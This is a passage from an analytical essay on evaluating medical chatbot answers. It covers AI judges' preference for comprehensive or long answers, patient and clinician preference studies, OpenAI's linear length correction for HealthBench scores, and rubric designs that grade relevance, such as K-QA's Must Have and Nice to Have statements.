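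Agreement is usually higher for a model's average score than for single answers, though a consistent preference for one model's style still affects the averages. The GPT-4 judge ranked the six models in the rare-disease study in the same order as the specialists, except that it swapped two adjacent models. In *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a judge's scores correlated at 0.98 with the verdicts of two final-year medical students, compared with 0.80 for BERTScore.

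If judges rewarded coverage above everything else, their scores should correlate more strongly with experts' ratings of completeness than with their ratings of relevance. The evidence from Yim and colleagues is mixed. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with completeness and 0.26 with relevance on wound questions, but 0.23 and 0.34 on skin questions. The judges in that study had gold answers to consult, so the result is weak evidence about judges that have none.

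### How to read a disagreement

Some disagreements are only noise, and the one over the fine-tuned Llama may be too, so it makes sense to first score more answers both ways. If the disagreement persists, it probably has one of four causes.

| Cause | Typical scores | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is bloated | High recall, low precision, high judge score | Delete what this asker doesn't need, then run the judge again |
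| The gold answer is too narrow | Low precision, and a lower score from a judge that sees the gold answer than from one that doesn't | Ask a clinician who hasn't seen the gold answer whether the extra advice is necessary |
| The metric missed a paraphrase | Low precision and recall at a normal length, high judge score | Reword the answer in the gold answer's terms, then measure overlap again |
| The judge missed an error | High judge score, with overlap high or low | Check each decisive fact against the gold answer and a guideline |

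An overlap score can be the same whether the answer is bloated or the gold answer is too narrow, because in both cases the answer contains words that the gold answer lacks. Only someone who knows what the asker needs can tell which is the case. For the person who missed one pill, the advice on missing two or more is unnecessary. If the person hadn't said how many pills they had missed, that advice would be essential and the three-point gold answer would be too narrow.

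Trimming a bloated answer will almost always raise its F1, so the judge's score is more informative. That score will stay the same if the judge was crediting the core advice, and fall if the judge was giving credit for material this person didn't need.

Paraphrase is easier to confirm as the cause of a low score. If rewording "no backup method needed" as "no extra contraception necessary" raises the overlap score, the wording was the cause. Whoever rewords the answer has to be careful not to correct a mistake in it.

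Errors that the judge misses are the hardest to find, because the overlap score may miss them too. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts and a judge with the gold answer graded the same open-ended answers. Agreement was substantial (kappa 0.65), but the judge relied more on surface similarity to the gold answer and often missed errors of context. A high overlap score can be wrong for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues' GPT-4 judge gave high scores to some well-organised answers with serious mistakes about inheritance or how a disease works. It also penalised cautious wording more than the specialists did.

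A researcher can test a judge for this weakness by planting an error. Changing "you don't need any extra contraception" to "you need extra contraception" in the focused answer barely affects the overlap but reverses the advice. If the judge's score hardly changes, its high scores for other answers are poor evidence that those answers are correct.

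## Whether clinicians and patients prefer the comprehensive answer

An AI judge that scores the comprehensive pill answer higher may be choosing the answer people want. The judge stands in for people, usually clinicians or patients, and as with length in the Rwandan study, its preference for breadth is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds theirs. If patients would choose the comprehensive answer for 65 of 100 questions and the judge chooses it for 90, the bias is 25 percentage points.

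A judge that chose the comprehensive answer for 65 questions would match the patients overall, but these could be different questions from the ones where patients chose it. A harder problem is that people may prefer an answer that helps them less, for instance because it looks thorough. A judge with the same preference would predict what patients like, not what helps them. Testing the argument therefore requires evidence of what people understand and do after reading, as well as what they say they prefer.

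### Patients who found doctors' answers too short

Patients in a German study wanted more than the specialists wrote. Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, collected 200 real questions about weight-loss surgery and had GPT-4o and two specialists answer them. The 189 patients who rated the answers did not know who had written them. On a length scale from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal, the specialists' answers averaged 2.4 and GPT-4o's 3.4. Patients also gave GPT-4o 4.5 out of 5 for completeness, against 3.4 for the specialists. Overall, 64.9% preferred GPT-4o's answers and 18.5% preferred the specialists'.

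GPT-4o's answers were rated 0.4 points too long and the specialists' 0.6 points too short, so they missed the ideal length by similar amounts. GPT-4o's answers averaged only 607 characters, against 262 for the specialists'. On easy questions, the specialists averaged 162 characters, the same length as the focused pill answer, and patients rated these answers 2.3 for length, so they might find the focused pill answer curt. But the comprehensive one has about 870 characters, well above GPT-4o's average, so the study doesn't show that patients would want all of it. An answer of intermediate length might suit them best.

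Patients and experts also disagreed about completeness. A third specialist, who also didn't know the source of the answers, found the two sets similarly complete but judged one of GPT-4o's answers potentially dangerous because it lacked critical information. Patients can tell whether they want more information, but they can't easily tell which important fact is missing. Their overall preference may also partly reflect tone, since they rated GPT-4o's answers as considerably more empathetic.

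The choice of comparison matters too. In the international study *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, patients rated ChatGPT's answers 0.70 points higher on a seven-point scale than text from hospital and similar websites. Some found the websites superficial and praised ChatGPT's more detailed explanations. But a general web page isn't a focused answer to one person's question, so patients may have preferred ChatGPT's answers because they were more specific.

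People may also be content with however much information they receive, and those who like extra details might not have missed them. In *Application of artificial intelligence as postoperative support for patients undergoing thoracic surgery*, most patients who received extra details from ChatGPT appreciated them. Of the 15 who said that it had answered only what they asked, just one wanted more.

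Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, asked 191 American caregivers to rate 1,146 GPT-4o answers about children's infections on eight qualities and on overall satisfaction. They then estimated how each quality related to satisfaction when the other ratings stayed the same. The odds ratio was 2.53 for usefulness and 2.15 for thoroughness, but only 1.05 for comprehensiveness, which they defined as "the breadth of aspects covered in a single response". The uncertainty interval for comprehensiveness, 0.82 to 1.33, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Caregivers often complained that answers were too long, and preferred a chatbot that suggested follow-up questions to one that covered everything at once.

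This doesn't necessarily contradict the German results, because the German patients compared GPT-4o with terse specialists, while the caregivers saw pairs of chatbot answers in different styles. The caregivers may also have used the ratings for thoroughness and breadth partly interchangeably, because the two are close in meaning. If so, the estimate for breadth is too low.

### Physicians who preferred AI answers to their colleagues'

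In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) asked 52 physicians to rank anonymous answers to questions from a Reddit medical forum. In 118 of 150 comparisons, GPT-4's answer ranked above the one a verified physician had posted on the forum. The meta-analysis *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports a similar preference in an earlier study by Ayers and colleagues, where evaluators rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers as good or very good, against 22.1% of physicians' answers.

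Such surveys show that physicians can prefer an AI answer, but not that they prefer it for its breadth. Brooks and colleagues didn't separate the effect of length from those of accuracy, tone or polish. A doctor replying to a stranger on a forum may also write less carefully than one replying to a patient.

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians' answers to real questions about medicines scored higher than ChatGPT's despite being shorter, with a median of 77 words against 186. However, the evaluators recognised ChatGPT's answers at least 98.6% of the time, so their opinion of AI could have influenced the scores.

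Comparing one AI answer with another avoids that problem. For *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a website where clinicians submit their own questions, read answers from two unnamed models and choose one. Across 1,571 choices, the preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Clinicians explained 153 of their choices. About a third mentioned depth or detail, more than any other quality, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. One clinician, however, called an answer "a bit unwieldy" and asked for a brief one.

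Wu and colleagues then estimated the effect of length while controlling for which models wrote the answers and for headings, lists, bold text and citations. Length no longer had a significant effect, and they concluded that it contributes little to how clinicians perceive quality. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the estimate was still positive (0.118, with an interval from −0.073 to 0.322) and a modest preference for length remains possible. Also, if a model often wins because it writes detailed answers, the analysis can count those wins as the model's general strength rather than as an effect of detail.

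Clinicians also chose quickly, taking a median of 55 seconds per pair. Two answers of this length contain roughly 1,300 words, which take more than five minutes to read at a typical adult speed. Unless they read most of the text while the models were still generating it, many clinicians must have skimmed. Their choices may therefore partly reflect how detailed an answer looks.

### Doctors who favoured conciseness

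Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, found that doctors preferred a small medical model to GPT-4o, partly for its conciseness. All four authors work for John Snow Labs, which developed the small model. Doctors compared the two models' outputs on new test cases without knowing which model had written each one, and voted separately on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. On summaries of clinical text, they preferred the small model for conciseness in 42% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%. The small model also led on factuality (47% to 25%) and relevance (48% to 25%).

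The result was weaker on open-ended medical questions, which are closest to the one about the missed pill. The small model led GPT-4o by five percentage points on factuality but did not beat it on clinical relevance. A summary has to be short to be useful, so it makes sense that conciseness helped more with summaries.

Doctors found the small model's text more concise, but they voted on conciseness separately, and nobody asked them how much it mattered to their overall choice. Kocaman and colleagues acknowledge that training for brevity may explain the model's lead on conciseness. They also describe the doctors as external contractors in one passage and as employees in another. The doctors agreed poorly with one another on factuality.

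The same study also used GPT-4o as a judge, instructing it to rank the outputs as a physician who has to make reliable decisions efficiently, with explicit emphasis on conciseness. Its ratings still differed considerably from the doctors'. Kocaman and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o recognised and favoured its own answers, but they also write that the small model did well under these criteria even with GPT-4o as the judge. The disagreement is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o favours long answers, but it does show that telling a judge to value conciseness doesn't guarantee agreement with doctors.

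Doctors agreed more reliably on conciseness than on the other two criteria, but doctors in the 2024 benchmark by Hosseini and colleagues hardly agreed on "efficiency". That criterion covered both unnecessary and missing content, which were planned as separate criteria until doctors suggested combining them. Two doctors may agree that one answer is shorter and still disagree about whether it is too short. The combined criterion also makes a vote hard to interpret, because a doctor who rejects an answer could be objecting to either problem. Doctors in the benchmark preferred Llama 3.1 405B to GPT-4o on every criterion, but answers were limited to three sentences, so this is little evidence about whether doctors prefer broader answers.

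How doctors edit AI drafts may tell us more about their preferences than their votes do. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors reviewed AI-written answers to patients' questions and could change them before they went out. The doctors edited only 34 of 144 answers, but their edits typically shortened the text, from an average of 356 characters to 264. Leaving a draft unedited didn't necessarily mean approval, because doctors said they often left an answer alone if it was "not completely wrong".

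### Who is asking, and what could go wrong

The reader's task explains some of the disagreement. In the MedArena data, Wu and colleagues found that depth and detail made up 75% of the reasons clinicians gave when they wanted help with documentation. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned presentation and clarity. The percentages are rough because few clinicians gave reasons, but the difference is plausible. A clinician who asks for a template can delete the parts that don't apply, whereas a patient often can't tell which parts those are. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), eight of the 15 participants were unsure how to interpret long blocks of health information that didn't indicate which points mattered most.

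Length matters more when the reader needs help urgently. *Please Reach Out* (2026) examined how eight models reply to people who disclose mental health problems. The replies averaged 358 words, and when they included a helpline, it was usually in the second half. One model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote an average of 885 words before the first helpline. Such replies would get full credit on a checklist item like "mentions a helpline", even though a person in crisis might stop reading long before reaching it. But someone preparing for an appointment next month might value a comprehensive answer.

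Whether an addition helps can also depend on the situation. The caregivers surveyed by Huang and colleagues trusted an answer with a medical disclaimer more than one without it when the risk was high, but less when the risk was low.

The best argument for comprehensive answers is safety. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. For each case, physicians rated how much harm could result from taking or omitting each possible action. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A judge that rewarded brevity without checking for omissions could therefore favour dangerous advice.

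These were complicated cases that called for a full plan, though, not single questions from patients. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Prompts that encouraged complete recommendations improved the general models' scores but lowered those of specialised clinical tools that look up sources.

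An omission can also leave an answer incomplete without making it unsafe. If an answer about the missed pill doesn't say to take it, the person could become pregnant. If it leaves out sexually transmitted infections, the person learns less about contraception but still handles the missed pill correctly. A judge that deducts equally for both omissions will favour the comprehensive answer even where the focused one is just as safe.

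### Whether longer answers help people understand and decide

Readers may not use all the good advice an answer contains. In NOHARM's randomised study of 101 physicians, AI assistance improved their plans, but Wu and colleagues found that the physicians often left out appropriate recommendations the AI had given them. If they had included all of these recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and the AI's own answers.

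Members of the public had even more trouble. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them to name relevant conditions and decide what to do. When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. This was worse than the control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

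Part of the problem was that people gave the models too little information, but they also struggled to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selection was barely more accurate than the full set. We therefore shouldn't assume that readers can find the right point in a broad answer. However, the researchers didn't vary the length of the answers, and the models they used (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old.

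Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) did vary length in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*. They randomly assigned 334 American adults to one of three consent forms for the same trial of a stroke drug, then asked them 14 questions about it without letting them look back at the form.

| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
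| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Questions answered correctly | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |

Almost everyone felt well informed, including the readers of the long form, who got about a third of the questions wrong. Satisfaction ratings like those in the chatbot studies could miss a difference in understanding this large. Readers of the short form scored about as well as readers of the long one, which had five times as many words, but readers of the medium form scored better than both.

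The long form was also harder to read, so its poor result can't be due to length alone. The medium and short forms were about equally easy to read, so comparing them is more informative, although the short form may have omitted some of the information needed to answer the questions. Even the short form is longer than most chatbot answers. The trial therefore can't establish an ideal length for medical advice, but it shows that readers' impressions don't reliably indicate how much they have understood.

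Medium-length explanations also did best in a small experiment with AI-written text. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 people judge 42- to 150-word AI explanations of reasoning problems. When the AI's conclusion was wrong, people had an estimated 54% chance of noticing with a medium-length explanation, 25% with a short one and 31% with a long one. Only seven explanations contained an error, so each figure depends on two or three problems, some of which may have been easier than others.

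Other evidence suggests that how an answer explains something matters as well as its length. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, adults recruited online better understood a letter that GPT-4 had written to be accessible than a conventional one (median scores of 4 and 2), but the study didn't isolate the effect of length. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that longer replies from an AI tutor were associated with lower understanding, but that concrete elaboration was associated with higher understanding at a given length. These are correlations, and the tutor may have written more when a student was already confused.

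None of these experiments gave patients either a focused or a comprehensive answer to the same medical question and recorded what they did next. For the missed-pill question, researchers could give people one answer or the other at random, then ask whether they would take the pill now and whether they would use condoms. If more readers of the comprehensive answer than of the focused one wrongly thought they needed extra contraception, the judge's preference for it would be a mistake, even if those readers liked it better.

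An AI judge may be a poor substitute for that test. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), a language model predicted how easy people would find hospital discharge summaries. It rated the longer summaries only "extremely easy" or "somewhat easy", but 30% of people placed one of them in the two most difficult categories. A judge that makes this mistake will underestimate how much harder the extra text makes an answer to understand.

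## Correcting scores for answer length

The simplest way to stop long answers from getting undeserved credit is to take points off for length. Researchers first did this for general chat answers. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In 2024, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues published a length-controlled version, which estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's.

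OpenAI introduced a simpler correction for medical answers with HealthBench Professional in April 2026. The benchmark shares HealthBench's rubric formula and has 525 conversations in which physicians use a chatbot for consultations, documentation and research. According to *MDIA*, OpenAI selected these conversations from 15,079 with physicians in 50 countries. Answers written by physicians scored 43.7 out of 100, and OpenAI's best system, ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored 59.0.

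### How the correction works

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) outlines the method. OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings, so that the same model answered both briefly and at length, and fitted a straight line to the relationship between length and score. The slope of that line is the number of points that an extra 500 characters typically earns, and the correction takes those points away again:

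> adjusted score = raw score − slope × (characters − 2,000) / 500

On a scale from 0 to 100, the slope is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional and 2.99 for the original HealthBench. It is 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, a variant containing the more challenging conversations, and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, a variant that uses only criteria validated by at least two physicians. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate as longer ones lose them.

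For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a raw score of 68.2 on HealthBench Professional, with answers averaging 3,185 characters. That is 1,185 characters over the 2,000-character threshold, or 2.37 blocks of 500. At 1.47 points per block, the deduction is 3.5 points, which leaves an adjusted score of 64.7.

The correction is linear, so moving the threshold from 2,000 characters to 1,000 would lower every HealthBench score by the same 6 points and leave the ranking unchanged. Only the slope affects which model comes first. The threshold isn't a judgement about the ideal answer length.

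OpenAI corrects for length because longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and unnecessary length makes an answer less useful to patients and clinicians. It accepts that longer answers may be better when the additional information is valuable, but notes that developers could also use length to raise a score without making the model safer or more useful. The correction should work best against this last problem, because a model that only becomes wordier should lose about as many points as it gains, at least if it is similar to the models OpenAI used to fit the line.

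### Rankings before and after

The correction makes a considerable difference to the HealthBench scores in the Astra system card.

| Model | Average characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |

GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.8 points before the correction and trails it by 0.5 afterwards. GPT-5.5's answers were 549 characters longer on average, so the correction lowers its score by 3.3 points relative to Sol's. Astra, the newest model, moves from third place to first.

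The reversal that puts Sol ahead of GPT-5.5 is fragile. The two models would have tied if the estimated slope had been 15% lower, at 2.55 instead of 2.99. On HealthBench Professional, the same five models finish in the same order with or without the correction.

OpenAI designed the correction and ranks its own models with it, which invites suspicion. However, it published the same four slopes in May 2026, four months before Astra's system card, so it can't have chosen them to suit Astra's results. It also says it doesn't mention the penalty in the models' prompts. The penalty could still influence training, because a developer who knows the rule has an incentive to make answers shorter.

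The correction has a larger effect on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports a raw score of 67.1 on HealthBench, which falls to 57.8 after the correction, and 73.4 on HealthBench Professional, which falls to 59.8. Under the formula, these drops imply that its answers averaged about 3,600 characters on the first benchmark and 6,600 on the second, roughly twice as long as Astra's on both. On HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 is 5.2 points ahead of Astra by raw score but 4.9 points behind by adjusted score.

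This comparison between companies is rough because Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The slope may also be different for Opus 5, since OpenAI estimated it from its own models. A different judge may give more or less credit for the same extra text, and a different model may add more or less useful material when it writes at length. Anthropic could test this by running Opus 5 at several verbosity settings, having Opus 4.8 grade the answers and checking whether the slope is still close to 1.47. There is some independent evidence that Opus 5 writes too much, because Anthropic found in its safety tests that the model's answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts.

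### Why the slopes differ so much

Adding 500 characters to an answer raises its score by about twenty times as many points on HealthBench Hard as on HealthBench Consensus. One likely reason is that models have far more points left to gain on Hard. In an OpenAI chart of seven older models, scores ranged from 0.0 to 46.2 on Hard and from 88.7 to 96.5 on Consensus.

Dividing each slope by the number of points a model missed roughly corrects for this. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, based on its raw scores.

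| Benchmark | Slope (points per 500 characters) | Points GPT-5.5 missed | Slope as a share of missed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 66.2 | 5.9% |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 41.6 | 7.2% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 42.8 | 3.4% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 4.3 | 4.7% |

Measured this way, the slope on Hard is only about 1.3 times the slope on Consensus. The calculation uses only one model, whereas OpenAI fitted its lines to several, but it suggests that lack of room for improvement could explain most of the gap.

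The low slope may also be due to what the consensus criteria cover. They tend to cover essentials, such as emergency referrals, which fit in a short answer and can be hard to find in a long one. If this is the main reason, extra length mostly earns points for details that fewer doctors consider essential, which would be a good argument for deducting those points.

OpenAI could test the two explanations by running weaker models, those that score 70 or 80 on Consensus, at several verbosity settings. If their scores rose steeply with length, the low slope would be due to a lack of room for improvement. If their scores hardly rose, the criteria would be the better explanation.

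### Testing the correction on the missed pill

The correction does little when a rubric awards points for breadth, as the two pill answers show. Under the invented rubric, the focused answer scored 64.7 out of 100 and the comprehensive one 88.2. Both are well under 2,000 characters, so both gain points. With the HealthBench slope, the focused answer (162 characters) gains 11.0 and the comprehensive one (about 870) gains 6.8, which brings their scores to 75.7 and 95.0. The gap narrows from 23.5 points to 19.3.

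The comprehensive answer ends with a sentence about sexually transmitted infections. The length correction deducts 0.7 points for its 118 characters, but the sentence also meets a criterion worth 2 of the 34 available points, or 5.9 on a scale of 100. Including it therefore raises the score by about 5.2 points, even though this person didn't ask about infections.

The slope averages over everything a model adds when it writes more, including repetition and explanations that add no points. A sentence that meets a criterion adds far more points than that average. The correction can therefore cancel the benefit of wordiness but not of covering one more criterion. A model trained on corrected scores might learn to write dense lists of topics, which could be harder to read than the long answers they replaced.

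A short but broad answer loses almost nothing under the length correction. The 60-word version of the comprehensive answer, at about 350 characters, would keep every positive point and gain 9.9 points for brevity, 1.1 fewer than the focused answer would.

The correction also deducts the same amount for words the person needs. The deduction for advice on missing two or more pills would be the same whether the advice was irrelevant or the person needed it because they hadn't said how many they had missed. OpenAI's method can't separate the two cases because a model told to write more adds both useful and useless material, and the slope combines their effects. Separating them would require a design that identifies irrelevant content.

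### Where a straight line fails

A straight line implies that the first 500 characters of an answer are worth as much as the tenth 500. This is implausible, since most answers to a simple question give the decisive advice early. The correction would add 0.6 points for cutting 100 characters from either the focused pill answer or a 6,000-character answer, although the cut would remove one of the focused answer's three core points and might remove nothing of value from the longer one.

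The problem is clearest with a blank answer, which is 2,000 characters under the threshold and so would gain 12 points on HealthBench and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard. Provided it incurred no penalty points, its score on Hard would beat the 7.9 that OpenAI's older o1 model scored in the OpenAI chart, although that score is unadjusted and OpenAI has since updated the benchmark's software. On most questions, a very short answer loses more on the rubric than it gains for brevity, but a model that refuses to answer, or refers every user to a pharmacist, still gets the bonus.

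Some evidence from medical answers also suggests a curve. On HealthBench Professional, the *MDIA* system's answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 21 points more than shorter ones, but those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged only another 3 points more. OpenAI's straight-line correction instead assumes a steady gain of 2.9 points per 1,000 characters. If the curve is real, the correction is too lenient on very short answers and too harsh on moderately long ones that add useful detail. However, the short and long answers were responses to different questions, and some of the short ones may have been failed responses to hard questions. OpenAI's method avoids that problem by running the same models at several settings, so its data could show whether the curve is real.

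The slope is twice as steep on HealthBench as on HealthBench Professional. Room for improvement can't explain the difference, because GPT-5.5 missed about the same number of points on both. But its answers averaged 2,313 characters on HealthBench and 3,818 on HealthBench Professional, so an extra 500 characters is an increase of 22% on the first and 13% on the second. Per 10% of additional length, the slopes are much closer, at 1.4 points on HealthBench and 1.1 on HealthBench Professional. A correction based on percentages might fit both benchmarks better, and it would no longer treat the first 500 characters of an answer the same as the tenth 500.

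### Objections from a competing developer

*MDIA* gives the most detailed criticism of the correction. Its authors work for TietAI, which sells the system, so they had a commercial reason to object. An earlier version of their system wrote answers averaging 4,383 characters, so the correction lowered its score by 7.0 points on a benchmark where they wanted to beat ChatGPT for Clinicians. They disclose this interest and point out that OpenAI has one too, because it runs the benchmark and sells models that compete on it.

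Their main objection is that the extra characters may be clinically appropriate. References, caveats, explanations and warnings about a particular patient's contraindications all take space, and valid answers in their data were often 2,000 to 3,000 characters long. They suggest leaving references and supplementary material out of the count. That seems reasonable for references, which a reader can skip, but exempting supplementary material would allow a developer to move the advice on missing two or more pills into an appendix and earn the points for it without any deduction.

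They also argue that the penalty isn't a reliable measure of quality, because two judges disagreed about the effect of shortening. They limited their system's answers to 3,000 characters and instructed it to "cut verbosity, never content", keeping details such as doses and warning signs. The average length fell to 2,789 characters. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell from 67.7 to 65.9. (A footnote in the paper gives the Gemini scores in the opposite order, but the results table and the discussion both report a fall.)

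The two judges may have disagreed less than it appears. By the paper's calculation, the shorter answers reduced the length penalty by 4.7 points, yet the GPT-5.4 score rose by only 1.1, so the uncorrected score must have fallen by about 3.6 points. Gemini's score fell as well. Both judges therefore found that the shorter answers met fewer criteria, and the GPT-5.4 score rose only because of the correction. This casts doubt on the paper's claim that the limit preserved the clinical content, unless the judges had been giving credit for wording instead of substance. However, each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for much of either change.

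These results can't show whether the lost points mattered. The correction made the shorter version score higher, which is appropriate if the points were for details a clinician would skip, but rewards a worse answer if they were for warnings a patient needed. The paper recommends asking clinicians to review how quality changes with length, and testing whether the benefit of added length levels off. Both would help, regardless of TietAI's interest in the outcome.

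### Correcting too much

A correction can also replace one bias with its opposite. Most of the reward models in *One Bias After Another* were better at recognising a correct maths solution when it was concise. Some recent reward models therefore appear to overcorrect for length so much that they reject correct solutions because they are long.

Overcorrecting for length could be more dangerous in medicine than in grade-school maths. A long maths solution rarely has an advantage, but a model that shortens a medical answer may drop a warning. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions. A model trained on scores that penalise length too heavily could learn to make more of these errors, and its adjusted score might still rise.

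OpenAI's correction shouldn't overcorrect on average for the models and judge used to fit the line, since it subtracts only the points their extra length added. It could still overcorrect for a model that uses its extra words well, or if the judge gives little credit for length. Even for OpenAI's own models, the slope reflects what the rubrics reward, which may differ from what patients and clinicians value.

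A more direct check would be to have one model answer each question at two lengths and ask clinicians which answer they would rather the patient received. If adjusted scores matched their choices more often than raw scores did, the correction would be an improvement. If clinicians often chose the longer answer when the shorter one had the higher adjusted score, the slope would be too steep. A question about one missed pill might well need a different slope from a request for a full treatment plan.

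## Grading relevance directly

A length correction deducts as much for a necessary warning as for an equally long digression. To treat the two differently, a grading method must include a way to decide what the person asking needs. Existing designs do this with a separate score, checklist labels or a guideline, or leave the decision to the judge.

### Separate scores for omissions and irrelevant content

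In the simplest design, the judge checks separately whether the answer leaves out anything this asker needs and whether it contains anything they don't. In *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), people rated explanations of difficult medical terms separately for brevity and completeness. The two ratings were negatively correlated, and a combined score such as "efficiency" would have hidden this trade-off.

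Asking about each fault separately doesn't make the judge better at assessing it, though. The Rwandan study had a criterion for each fault, and most of its judges were still too lenient on irrelevant content. DeLucia and colleagues asked a separate question about omissions ("Does the answer omit any content it shouldn't?"), and their judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones.

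The wording of the relevance criterion also matters. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, includes "Answers the question asked" among its 23 criteria. The comprehensive pill answer would pass because it answers the question before moving on to four other topics. The criterion would catch the extra material only if it also required the rest of the answer to be useful to this person.

A rubric can also contradict itself. In one conversation in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks about screening. Two criteria award 7 points each, for listing screenings for other conditions and for giving general lifestyle advice, but four others penalise straying from the question. A language model had helped check the rubrics and found some internal inconsistencies, but only the physicians noticed criteria that were clinically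 redundant or too specific.

### Essential and optional points

Another approach is to label each point on the checklist as essential or optional and give little or no credit for the optional ones. It dates back at least to 2003, when assessors at TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, began grading answers by "nuggets", facts that an answer either contains or doesn't. The assessor lists the nuggets, marks each one "vital" if a good answer must contain it or "okay" if it is only good to have, then checks each answer against the list.

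In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) automated both steps with GPT-4o and tested the result on 301 general search queries. The automatic scores ranked systems much as human assessors did, but agreement on individual questions was weaker. The method measures only how many nuggets an answer contains, so surplus material doesn't lower the score, though the organisers limited answers to 400 words. The prompt for listing nuggets also includes an instruction to prefer those with "more interesting information", which isn't necessarily what the asker needs.

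Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024), in *K-QA*, applied the same idea to real questions from patients on K Health, an online medical service. Doctors answered 201 of the questions and split their answers into 1,589 statements. They labelled 892 of these "Must Have", meaning crucial to tell the patient, and 697 "Nice to Have". K-QA then calculates two scores:

> comprehensiveness = Must Have statements the answer conveys / all Must Have statements
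>
> hallucination count = statements of either type that the answer contradicts

Optional content doesn't raise an answer's comprehensiveness score, which counts only the Must Have statements that doctors considered essential. GPT-4 covered 57.5% of these statements in an average of 63 words, and 67.7% in 133 words when the prompt included three examples. Google's Bard used 242 words but covered 62.5%, less than GPT-4 did with examples.

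However, K-QA doesn't penalise irrelevant content either. Both pill answers contain all three gold points, so both would score 100%. The hallucination count covers only contradictions of the doctors' statements, so it would also miss false claims on topics they hadn't mentioned.

A rubric could instead cap the credit for optional points. In the invented rubric for the missed pill, the optional criteria are worth 12 points. If that credit were capped at 3 and the judge deducted 4 points for burying the answer, the focused answer would score 22/25 (0.88) and the comprehensive one 21/25 (0.84). Without the deduction, the comprehensive answer would score 1.00 and win, because a cap limits the reward for breadth without penalising it.

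Grading relevance this way depends on how the statements are labelled. The K-QA doctors agreed on their labels through discussion, which took only about 20 hours, compared with 400 for writing the answers. Their agreement doesn't show whether another group would have chosen the same labels. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) used GPT-4o to choose the essential statements for one set of questions. The model's labels matched a medical student's on 80.9% of the 293 statements both labelled, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.55.

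### ClinConsensus: a minimum number of criteria

A broad answer might also collect points for generic advice while missing what matters in the case. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, try to prevent this by giving no credit until an answer meets a minimum number of criteria. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. An answer that meets s criteria scores:

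> score = 0 if s is below 10, otherwise (s − 9) / 21

| Criteria met | Plain share of criteria | ClinConsensus score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30.0% | 0% |
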